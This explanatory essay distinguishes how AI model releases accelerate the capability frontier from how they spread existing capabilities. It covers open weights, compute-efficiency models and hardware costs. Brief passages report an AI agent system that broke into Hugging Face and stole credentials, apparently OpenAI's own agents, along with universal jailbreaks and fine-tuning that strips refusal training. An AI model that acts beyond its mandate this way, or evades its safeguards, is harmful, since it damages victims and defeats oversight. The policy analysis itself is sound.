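# Accelerating the AI Frontier versus Diffusing Existing Capabilities: The Two Effects of a Model Release

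## What a model release can change

An AI developer releases a model it has trained by letting people outside its staff use it. A release can have two effects, which people often conflate when arguing about AI policy. Acceleration brings forward the date on which a capability first exists anywhere. Diffusion increases the number or kinds of actors who have a capability that already exists. A capability here means a kind of task that an AI system can carry out at a stated level of reliability. The definition includes reliability because a system that repairs a faulty program in nine attempts out of ten is far more useful than one that succeeds in one out of ten.

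The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early form of the distinction in 2017. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Publishing such a model clearly gives more people access to it, but it is much harder to tell whether publication also brings the next advance sooner.

### Weights, and who holds them

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines them as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a network. During training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. A computer that holds the weights and some code to run them can then answer a question or write a program. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China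 Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Training is the expensive part, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that anyone who obtains the weights has the finished model without needing the resources to develop it.

The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. Customers use the model through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), and it runs on the developer's computers. CSET also counts models that only the developer's own staff can use as closed. In either case, the developer decides who can use the model and on what terms. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases that month from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all closed. The two from Anthropic show that a developer can set different access terms for versions of the same model. Claude Fable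 5.2 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some enterprise customers. Anthropic has also promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which implies that it may do so afterwards.

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it has published the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. According to the framework, the developer gives up the ability to gate access, monitor use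 and roll back the release. This account has some credibility because the framework was written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself.

Newspapers often call these models "open source", but most don't meet the traditional definition. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that open source traditionally means outsiders can also see the code and data and could rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Access to a capability depends on whether people can download the weights. The missing data matters little here, since people can run and adapt a model without knowing what it was trained on. Licence terms are also a weak barrier. Özcan and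 colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

At the end of 2026, most of the prominent open-weight developers are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Chinese models, including Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, hold most of the top places for popularity on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026). The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in the autumn (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*), and Amazon (2026) announced an open-weight model named Ergo on 1 December. Some developers offer both open and closed models. Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen models and also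 sells a closed one, Qwen4-Max.

### The frontier

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any existing AI system has reached at a given date, whether or not the system is public. The definition includes unreleased systems because a laboratory can use a model for some time before it sells access to it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would wait 14 days before it used a newly trained model for research on future ones. The article also mentions delays in launching models "internally and commercially", which are two separate steps. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation would have companies assess risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally,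 and would let regulators block internal use as well as commercial release.

A capability exists as soon as a system in some laboratory can do the task. Outsiders seldom learn when that happened, only that it was no later than the public launch.

The frontier also differs from one kind of task to another. In Amazon's figures for Ergo and its competitors, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, ahead of two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7, far behind Astra (67.9) and Opus 5.5 (61.2). The DeepSWE result does not show that Kimi held the frontier in software engineering. Amazon ran the test itself and did not include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI had put on sale in November, and it could not include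 models that laboratories had yet to release.

Companies use "frontier" more loosely. Amazon calls Ergo a frontier open-weight model, although Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's own unpublished engineering tasks and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Tse and colleagues apply the term to open-weight models that "approach or match" the frontier in areas where misuse would be dangerous. That scope is sensible for a safety framework, but a model that only approaches the frontier has not changed the date when any capability first appeared.

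### Two questions to ask of a release

A model release can change the date on which a capability first exists, and it can change who has that capability. Three invented cases show that a release can do one without the other. In each case, the capability is finding and repairing the fault in an unfamiliar program of 100,000 lines, with success in at least nine out of ten attempts.

In the first, a large laboratory called Alder trains a model in January that can do the repair task, and sells access through its own service. In July a smaller firm, Birch, publishes the weights of a model that is weaker than Alder's on most tasks but can also do this one. The capability has existed since January, but Birch's release gives more people access to it. Programmers in countries where Alder sells nothing can now repair programs this way, as can a hospital that is not allowed to send its code to an outside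 company and a thief whose account Alder had closed. Alder's customers already had the capability, though they may now pay less for it. If Birch's model succeeded at the task only five times in ten, its release would spread a lesser capability instead.

Now suppose no system can yet do the task, and in March a laboratory called Cedar finishes a model that can. Cedar's engineers use it in-house for three months, and in June the company starts selling access to fifty customers it has vetted. The capability dates from March, though anyone following the news would say June. It has spread, but only to Cedar's staff and later the fifty customers, and Cedar can cut off any of those customers.

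In the last case, a company called Dunmore finishes such a record-setting model in March and publishes the weights the same day, so anyone with the hardware to run it can use the new capability immediately. Training the model moved the frontier, and publishing the weights spread the capability. If Dunmore had kept the weights private, the capability would still date from March. Publication can affect the date of an advance only indirectly, through what other developers build with the weights or through what Dunmore expected to gain from publishing when it decided to pay for the training.

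Real releases are rarely so clear-cut. Kimi K3 came close to Birch's position. Xinhua reported that it ranked third overall in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the release mainly diffused existing capabilities, but a model that ranks third overall could still be first at a particular task.

Diffusion here refers to who has a capability, though the word is also commonly used for the speed at which people and businesses adopt a technology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives adoption figures. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and the share of the population that does so exceeds half in some countries and probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Such numbers can double without anyone gaining a new capability,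 because more people use a service that was already open to them. Conversely, a criminal group that downloads a model its members could never have used through the developer's service is an example of diffusion, but it would hardly show in a count of users.

### What would have happened otherwise

Measuring either effect requires comparing the world with the release to the world as it would have been without it. Comparing dates before and after the release is not enough, because other developers are also making progress. If a rival would have managed the repair task in June, Cedar brought the capability forward by three months. If the rival was a week behind, Cedar brought it forward by only a week, even though it still set a record.

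The same reasoning applies to diffusion, where a release that widens access usually gives people that access sooner than they would otherwise have had it. The table adds an assumption to each invented case about what would have happened otherwise.

| Release | What would have happened otherwise | Change in the date of first existence | Change in who has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch opens a weaker model in July | Another firm opens an equal model in September | None | Anyone with the hardware has it two months sooner |
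| Cedar finishes a record-setting model in March and keeps it closed | A rival finishes an equal model in June and keeps it closed | Three months sooner | Cedar's staff have it from March, its fifty customers from June |
| Dunmore finishes a record-setting model in March and opens it | Dunmore never trains the model; a rival finishes a closed one in June, and another firm opens one the following January | Three months sooner | Anyone with the hardware has it ten months sooner |
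| Dunmore finishes a record-setting model in March and opens it | Dunmore trains the model but keeps it closed; another firm opens one the following January | None | Anyone with the hardware has it ten months sooner |

Dunmore appears twice because "without the release" can mean two things. A government deciding whether Dunmore may train the model should compare the release with a world in which the model does not exist. If the model is finished and the decision is whether to publish it, the right comparison is with the same model kept closed, and the immediate effect is then entirely diffusion. People can agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about acceleration because they are comparing the release with different alternatives.

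The concept of marginal risk in risk assessment uses the same kind of comparison. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines it as the additional risk that a model introduces relative to a baseline, such as the comparable risk from non-AI technology.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so estimates have to use a proxy, most naturally the date when the next developer reached the same level. Mathur reports Amodei's remark that the leading American AI companies are often a few months apart. On that figure, a company that sets a new record would bring that capability forward by a few months. The estimate is rough, and Amodei runs one of the companies in question. It may also be too low, because the runner-up may have worked faster after the leader showed that the task was possible, or may have learned from the leader's model. In either case, the runner-up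 would have taken longer without the leader.

One release can have both effects at different times. Suppose a university group experiments on the weights Birch published in July and finds a cheaper way to train models. Alder then adopts the method and reaches a new capability the next spring, a month earlier than it otherwise would have. Birch's release spread an existing capability in July and accelerated a new one nine months later, although Birch never came near the frontier. CSET lists faster research as a possible benefit of open models, but cautions that many people who gain access lack the computing power and data to do much with it.

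A developer can also advance the frontier first and diffuse the capability later. Cedar advanced the frontier in March with a closed model. If it publishes the weights two years later, the capability will begin to spread widely then, unless an equally capable open-weight model has already been released. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by months, so by then Cedar's weights might give hardly anyone a new capability.

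## A simple model of first arrival and later spread

Capabilities spread even when nobody publishes weights, because training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a small mathematical model of this process to explain why the developers with the largest budgets usually reach a capability first, and why others reach it later without anyone's help. The model also supplies the date on which each actor would have had the capability anyway, which had to be assumed in the invented cases of Birch, Cedar and Dunmore.

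### From money to performance

A developer spends an amount of money, i, on the computation that trains a model, which people in the field call compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations, b, the money buys. Pilz and colleagues write this as b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for the price performance of hardware. The quality of the training methods then determines what performance, p, those operations produce, so p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency. Together:

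p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word of a text. An actor gains a capability when its model's performance passes some threshold. Performance tends to rise smoothly as developers add compute, but a capability can appear abruptly.

Both functions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the operations per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, and they give two examples of the combined effect of cheaper hardware and better methods. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Both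 examples work out to a cost that falls by a factor of three to four each year.

The model adapts one from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examines whether methods that learn from less data would help small firms catch up with data-rich ones. The paper treats performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data, d. A better method changes f(d) to f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d, so a data set gives the performance that previously required a larger one. In the simplest versions, the method adds a fixed amount to d or multiplies d by a constant. The worked example below applies a constant multiplier to money instead of data.

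### One improvement, two effects

As training becomes more efficient, the curve on a graph of performance against spending shifts left and up. The leftward shift is called the access effect, because training a model to a given performance costs less and more actors can afford to do it. A given training budget also achieves higher performance, so the largest spenders reach new levels first. This upward shift is called the performance effect.

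Tucker and colleagues show that both effects come from the same improvement in data efficiency. Suppose more data always improves performance, and a new method makes d examples give the performance that used to take g(d), where g(d) is greater than d. An actor with d examples then gets a better result than before, which is the performance effect. Some smaller number of examples is now also enough for the performance that used to take d, which is the access effect. A method that helps small actors reach an old level of performance therefore also helps large actors reach a new one, unless performance has already hit a limit.

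Pilz and colleagues describe how a "Capability X" spreads through three groups: large compute investors who try to advance the frontier, secondary actors with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little. At the start, nobody can train a model that has X. When efficiency improves, the large investors can train one, while the other groups' models get better but still lack X. After further improvements the secondary actors can do it too, and eventually so can an individual. By then the large investors are well past X and have found other capabilities. The order of the three groups never changes, because each efficiency gain makes everyone's budget go further by the same factor.

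The result depends on the simplifying assumptions that each actor spends a constant amount, all actors have the same access to better hardware and methods, and each can use only the models it trains itself.

Data on real models show a similar pattern, in which developers set new records mainly by using more compute, while matching older results took much less compute than before. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the compute used to train the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Below the frontier, efficiency mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15%,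 a level some model had already reached in January 2023, fell 50-fold. One test can't represent every capability, though, and the data end before most current models were released.

### When the largest spender loses its advantage

Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer gains almost nothing by spending more to improve them. Once the largest spenders reach the ceiling, they stop pulling ahead, and falling costs let everyone else catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect a similar but weaker effect wherever the returns to extra compute diminish quickly.

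A system can still become more useful when its score is near the ceiling. Tucker and colleagues calculate that a system with a 99% success rate completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, and one with a 99.9% success rate completes 999. Reliability is part of what defines a capability, so a gain of less than one percentage point can amount to a new capability. Large spenders may therefore keep finding capabilities first even where their scores have almost stopped rising.

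The argument also treats performance as a single scale on which more compute always helps, but a specialised system can be the first to do something without much compute. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and used about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3 did in the same year.

Access to new methods is unequal in practice. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips and probably pay less to use them than outside customers do. Pilz and colleagues conclude that such advantages mostly widen the leaders' margin, since the leaders can hire the researchers who find new methods. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in compute efficiency between developers, but mainly in smaller models, where some were up to 61 times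 as efficient as others. A 61-fold advantage would easily outweigh a rival having ten times the budget. Differences in efficiency mattered little at the frontier, which suggests that good methods help a small spender match existing models cheaply more than they help it set records.

Even methods that everyone knows may favour large budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved the same modest fraction at every size. The exception was the transformer, the network design behind current language models. To reach a low level of performance, it needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design, and to reach a higher level, 29 times less. If that pattern continues at larger scales, the largest developers have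 gained far more from the transformer than small ones.

That condition is far from certain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to training runs about 100,000 times larger than their experiments. The direction of the finding still matters for the access effect, because as X gets cheaper, the training run that produces it gets smaller, and so does any saving that depends on size. The last steps down to a very small budget could then take longer than a constant rate implies.

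Spending also grows unequally. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment in training compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest investors. This widens the gap between the leaders and everyone else, but it can also change who leads. The model predicts only that the largest spender at the time will tend to be first, and a newcomer can become the largest spender.

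### Adding a release of weights

The third simplification is that actors can use only the models they train. This stops being true once a developer sells access to its model, and if a developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the model without paying to train it.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. A company spends $100 million on a training run and produces the first model with capability X. The cost of training such a model then falls threefold a year, to about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. An actor with a budget of i dollars can afford its own version after t years, where

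t = log(100,000,000 / i) / log 3

An actor with $10 million can train a model with X after about 2.1 years, and an actor with $1 million can after about 4.2 years. If the company still spends $100 million on a training run after 2.1 years, it gets performance that would have cost $1 billion at the start. The access effect has put X within reach of the $10 million actor, and the performance effect has kept the company just as far ahead as before.

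Now suppose the company publishes the weights four months after X first exists. Training an equivalent model would still cost $69 million at that point, but other actors can use the published model instead. Both smaller actors therefore have X in month four, provided they can run the model. This is 21 months sooner than otherwise for the $10 million actor and 46 months sooner for the $1 million actor. Publishing the weights does not change the date on which X first existed.

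The timing of the release matters most to the richer of the two actors. If the company waited two years to publish, the $10 million actor would get the model only about a month before it could afford to train its own. The $1 million actor would still get it more than two years early. An open release mainly affects people who are far from being able to train the model themselves.

### Bringing the next capability forward

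The same example can include acceleration. Suppose the next capability, Y, would cost $300 million to train with the methods available on the first day, three times as much as X. The company's budget stays at $100 million and training efficiency triples each year, so the company reaches Y after one year.

Now suppose the published weights help researchers find an improvement that makes everyone's methods 10% more efficient, beyond what they would have found anyway. The company then needs a further gain of about 2.7 times instead of 3, and it reaches Y roughly one month earlier, because the field would otherwise have taken about a month to gain 10%. To bring Y forward by six months, the release would have to make methods 73% more efficient.

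In this example, only the company's own efficiency affects when Y arrives. If the improvement reaches the $10 million actor but not the company, that actor gets better models, but Y arrives no sooner, because the actor would need methods ten times as efficient as the company's just to match it. An improvement therefore speeds up the next capability only if it reaches whoever is closest to achieving it.

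The effect also depends on whether the gain happens once or continues. A one-time 10% gain brings every later capability forward by the same one month. If the release made all later progress 10% faster, each step that used to take a year would take about eleven months. Y would arrive a month early, the capability after it two months early, and so on.

No measurement supports the 10% assumption. One reason to doubt a large figure is that weights don't include the training data. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the gains from newer model designs with those from newer training data between 2019 and 2025, and credits most of the progress to data. Epoch AI also thinks that better data accounts for most of the improvement in training efficiency. A rival that studies published weights would have to work out the data improvements for itself.

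Growth in spending makes the acceleration smaller. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the past decade. If the company's training budget grew that quickly, it would reach Y after six and a half months, and the 10% gain would save about 17 days. An actor whose budget stayed at $10 million would fall further behind, getting Y about 2.6 years after the company, compared with 2.1 years for X.

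### Whether threefold a year is realistic

In the example, cost falls threefold a year through a combination of cheaper hardware and better methods. Most published estimates cover only methods, measuring how much less compute is needed to reach a given performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.3 times each year through hardware, and *From AGI to ASI* uses about 1.5. With a middle figure of 1.4, better methods must cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.1 each year for the total cost to fall threefold.

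That matches the lowest of the main estimates. Gundlach and colleagues added up the savings from the individual innovations they could account for and put the improvement at about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. Most later work starts from a slightly higher figure. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used 231 models from the same years and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of 2.7 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4 times a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

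Newer estimates are considerably higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and modeled it as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and then measured how quickly b rose among frontier models. They found that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 6 each year. The same equation also gives the performance effect. With compute held constant, better methods alone would have raised the score by about 0.3 points a year, while frontier scores actually rose by 0.55 points a year.

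By that estimate, methods account for roughly half of frontier progress, far more than Mertens and colleagues found. Neither result is conclusive. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from 1 to 50 times a year for the access effect and from 0.1 to 0.5 points for the performance effect, depending on which Llama family they used. Mertens and colleagues relied mainly on one test.

The highest estimate concerns catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. Compute on the median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and the weighted average fall was a factor of about 60. The author expected a factor of 20 the following year,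 with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The individual lines behind those averages range from 2 times a year to 30,000, and some are based on only two or three models. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. The critic and the author agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

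Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows that the task is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied for 3% of the training compute. The older estimates also leave out training done after the main run, including training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's article gives its author's guess for all training combined as a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

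The table applies these rates to the worked example, with hardware improving by a factor of 1.4 a year and the company's budget constant. The last column leaves out MIRI's estimate because it describes catching up rather than progress at the frontier.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost | $10 million actor can train X after | $1 million actor can train X after | A 10% gain brings Y forward by |
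|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 2.9 times | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 32 days |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 times | 3.8 times | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 26 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 8.4 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 16 days |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 14 times | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 13 days |
| MIRI | 20 times | 28 times | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | – |

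Threefold a year is therefore probably too low, especially for actors copying an existing capability. A higher rate makes both effects of a release smaller. At MIRI's rate, the $10 million actor could train its own model with X after about eight months, so a release in month four would save it four months instead of 21.

The rate has much less influence on how the two effects compare. If followers and leaders improve at the same rate, closing a tenfold budget gap takes about 24 times as long as finding a single 10% gain, whatever that rate is, because log 10 is about 24 times log 1.1. If followers improve faster than leaders, as MIRI's figures suggest, the ratio is smaller. It is about 10 when followers improve 28-fold a year and leaders improve 3.8-fold.

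## How downloadable weights widen who has a capability

When the company in the worked example publishes its weights, the $10 million actor and the $1 million actor gain capability X only if they can run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a developer has made available from what people can access, meaning what they have the hardware, skills and other resources to use. A release diffuses a capability only to people who have this access.

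### From publication to use

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which takes about a day and a half to download over a 100-megabit connection. People whom a closed service has banned or blocked can download them. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, this includes everyone in a blocked region who would have used the service well. A download site may ask for an account, but people can get a copy from someone else, even on a USB stick.

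Next, someone has to host the model, which means running it on a computer that answers requests. Users can do this on their own or rented machines, or pay a company to do it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reports that demand had forced Moonshot to pause new subscriptions to K3, although its API stayed open. Other hosts could therefore serve some of the customers Moonshot couldn't accept.

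The choice of host affects who gains. A hospital that may not send patient records outside has to run the model on machines it controls, because a third-party host would receive the data just as a closed developer would. A local copy also helps researchers who want to repeat an experiment, because it stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a company can alter the model behind an API without notice. Some research, such as interpretability (the study of how a network produces its answers), needs the parameters themselves, which an ordinary API does not provide. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open release, adds the example of auditors who search a model for hidden faults before a business relies on it.

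Users can then fine-tune the model. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to fine-tune all of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, but methods that adjust only a small part of a model need less. Specialists in medicine or law can fine-tune a general model to make it more reliable at their own tasks. If Birch's model repaired programs five times in ten and a user's fine-tuning raised that to nine, the user would have a capability that Birch never released. This would still be diffusion, because Alder's model could already do the task.

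Finally, users share the models they have modified. Someone who can't fine-tune a model can download a version that another user has fine-tuned. Volunteers also publish quantized copies, which store each parameter in fewer bits. These copies can run on hardware with less memory, though their output is usually somewhat worse.

### What the developer gives up

A developer loses control of a model once people run the weights elsewhere, because it can't see their requests or close their accounts. Hosting companies can still monitor and ban their own customers, but a banned customer can move to another host or run the model privately. A download site can delete the files, which makes new copies harder to find, but existing copies still work.

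Only some safety measures are built into the weights. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and that training comes with the download. Filters that check a service's inputs and outputs are separate programs, so users who run the model themselves can leave them out. These users can also undo the trained refusals, sometimes very easily, according to AI Frontiers. Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards even though the user didn't intend it. Closed models that customers can fine-tune have the same weakness, but their developers can stop offering fine-tuning.

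Some open-weight models refuse so few harmful requests that users have little need to remove their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or the biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses, in tests by the safety organisation SaferAI. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

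Closed developers' control is also imperfect. According to the same article, the research group Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's refusals across many topics, in two closed models. Some people whom closed developers intend to refuse therefore already get what they want, so an open release adds less for them than it would if refusals always worked. However, a closed developer can fix such a weakness for every user at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

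Licence terms do little to restrain private users, but they give Moonshot some legal control over large hosts. The K3 licence requires a separate agreement with Moonshot for any company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. A large cloud company has good reason to comply, since Moonshot could find and sue it.

### A defender whom closed services refused

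In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. OpenAI later concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. This required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

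The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers. Using AI agents, the team reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. Z.ai had released the model only in June, according to Forkast.

Hugging Face could afford any model on the market, and the closed ones could probably have done the analysis, but the providers would not let it use their models for this task. It therefore lacked the capability in practice, which makes the case a clear example of diffusion to a defender. The size of the gain is less certain because Hugging Face did not name the models it was blocked from using, and outsiders can't check whether another closed service would have allowed the work. The company also has an interest in open models, since it runs the main site for sharing them, though it said it was not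 arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

Few victims of an attack have Hugging Face's engineers and hardware. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be good enough for a smaller organisation. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four of NVIDIA's small desktop machines. Neither claimed to have tested this on a real attack.

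### Hardware, skill and usefulness

Solaiman and colleagues group the barriers to access into three categories. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a model. Technical usability covers whether people can operate it, given their skills and the software around it. Utility covers whether it is useful to them once it runs, which depends partly on the languages it handles and the quality of its documentation.

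Kimi K3 shows how high the resourcing barrier can be. Its network contains 896 smaller networks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). This reduces the computation but not the memory needed, because all 1.56 terabytes have to stay loaded in case the next token uses different experts. A user on Hugging Face calculated that this takes at least eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, or sixteen of the smaller B200s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists a set-up with 32 of the older H200 chips, although *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how another user ran the model on 16. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). A larger set-up makes more sense for a business with many simultaneous users than for one person trying the model.

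The table gives approximate chip prices for models of different sizes. The prices for the three large models use Solaiman and colleagues' early 2025 figures of $25,000 for an H100 and $32,000 for an H200, and exclude servers and electricity.

| Model | Chips for one copy | Cost of the chips | Source for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 H200 | $512,000 | *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8 H200 | $256,000 | Solaiman and colleagues |
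| Llama 3.1 405B, at reduced precision | 8 H100 | $200,000 | Solaiman and colleagues |
| A compressed model of up to 40 billion parameters | 1 RTX 5090 | Under $2,500 | Epoch AI |

Renting chips makes K3 much more affordable to run. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour. This was a "spot" price, which usually means the provider can take the machines back at short notice. At that rate, eight hours would cost $512 and a month of continuous use would cost about $46,000. A small firm could afford an occasional day. But renters need an account with a cloud company, so someone who wants no oversight at all still has to buy the chips.

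Running a model this large also takes skill. Hyperstack found that 32 was the only workable number of H100s, because the chips have to divide parts of the network evenly between them. The user with sixteen H200s tried two programs for running the model, and one failed because of a memory fault. Customers of a closed service don't have to deal with any of this, and someone with little technical knowledge may find its simple chat page much easier to use than an open-weight model with no interface. Hosting companies and ready-made software make open-weight models easier to use, so a release can reach skilled organisations first and everyone else later.

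A model that runs well may still be of little use to some people. In Solaiman and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.1 supported eight languages and DeepSeek V3 supported dozens, including Swahili and Urdu. Publishing the weights of an English-language model would do little for someone who reads only Swahili. Poor documentation is another obstacle, because users then have to find out for themselves what a model can do and where it fails.

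Lambert expects even good open models to spread slowly through the economy. He thinks their main promise is that businesses will build specialised systems on them, which takes much longer than subscribing to a finished product.

### What fits on one computer

Most of these barriers shrink when a model fits on an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for the best open-weight models that run on a single gaming graphics card (GPU) to match the best models of any kind.

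Memory determined which models qualified. Epoch AI added up the space for the weights, for the text the model is working on, and for other software:

memory used = weights + working text + overhead

Compressed weights take about 0.54 bytes per parameter. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs 13.6 gibibytes of memory for its weights, 6.6 for about 8,000 tokens of text and 2 for overhead. The total of 22.2 gibibytes just fits on NVIDIA's RTX 4090 card. The newer RTX 5090 can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

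Epoch AI took the top small model and the top model overall at successive dates, fitted a straight line to each group's scores, and measured the average time gap between the lines. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on one RTX 5090, scored 74% in July 2025.

| Measure | Average lag of models on one consumer GPU |
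|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
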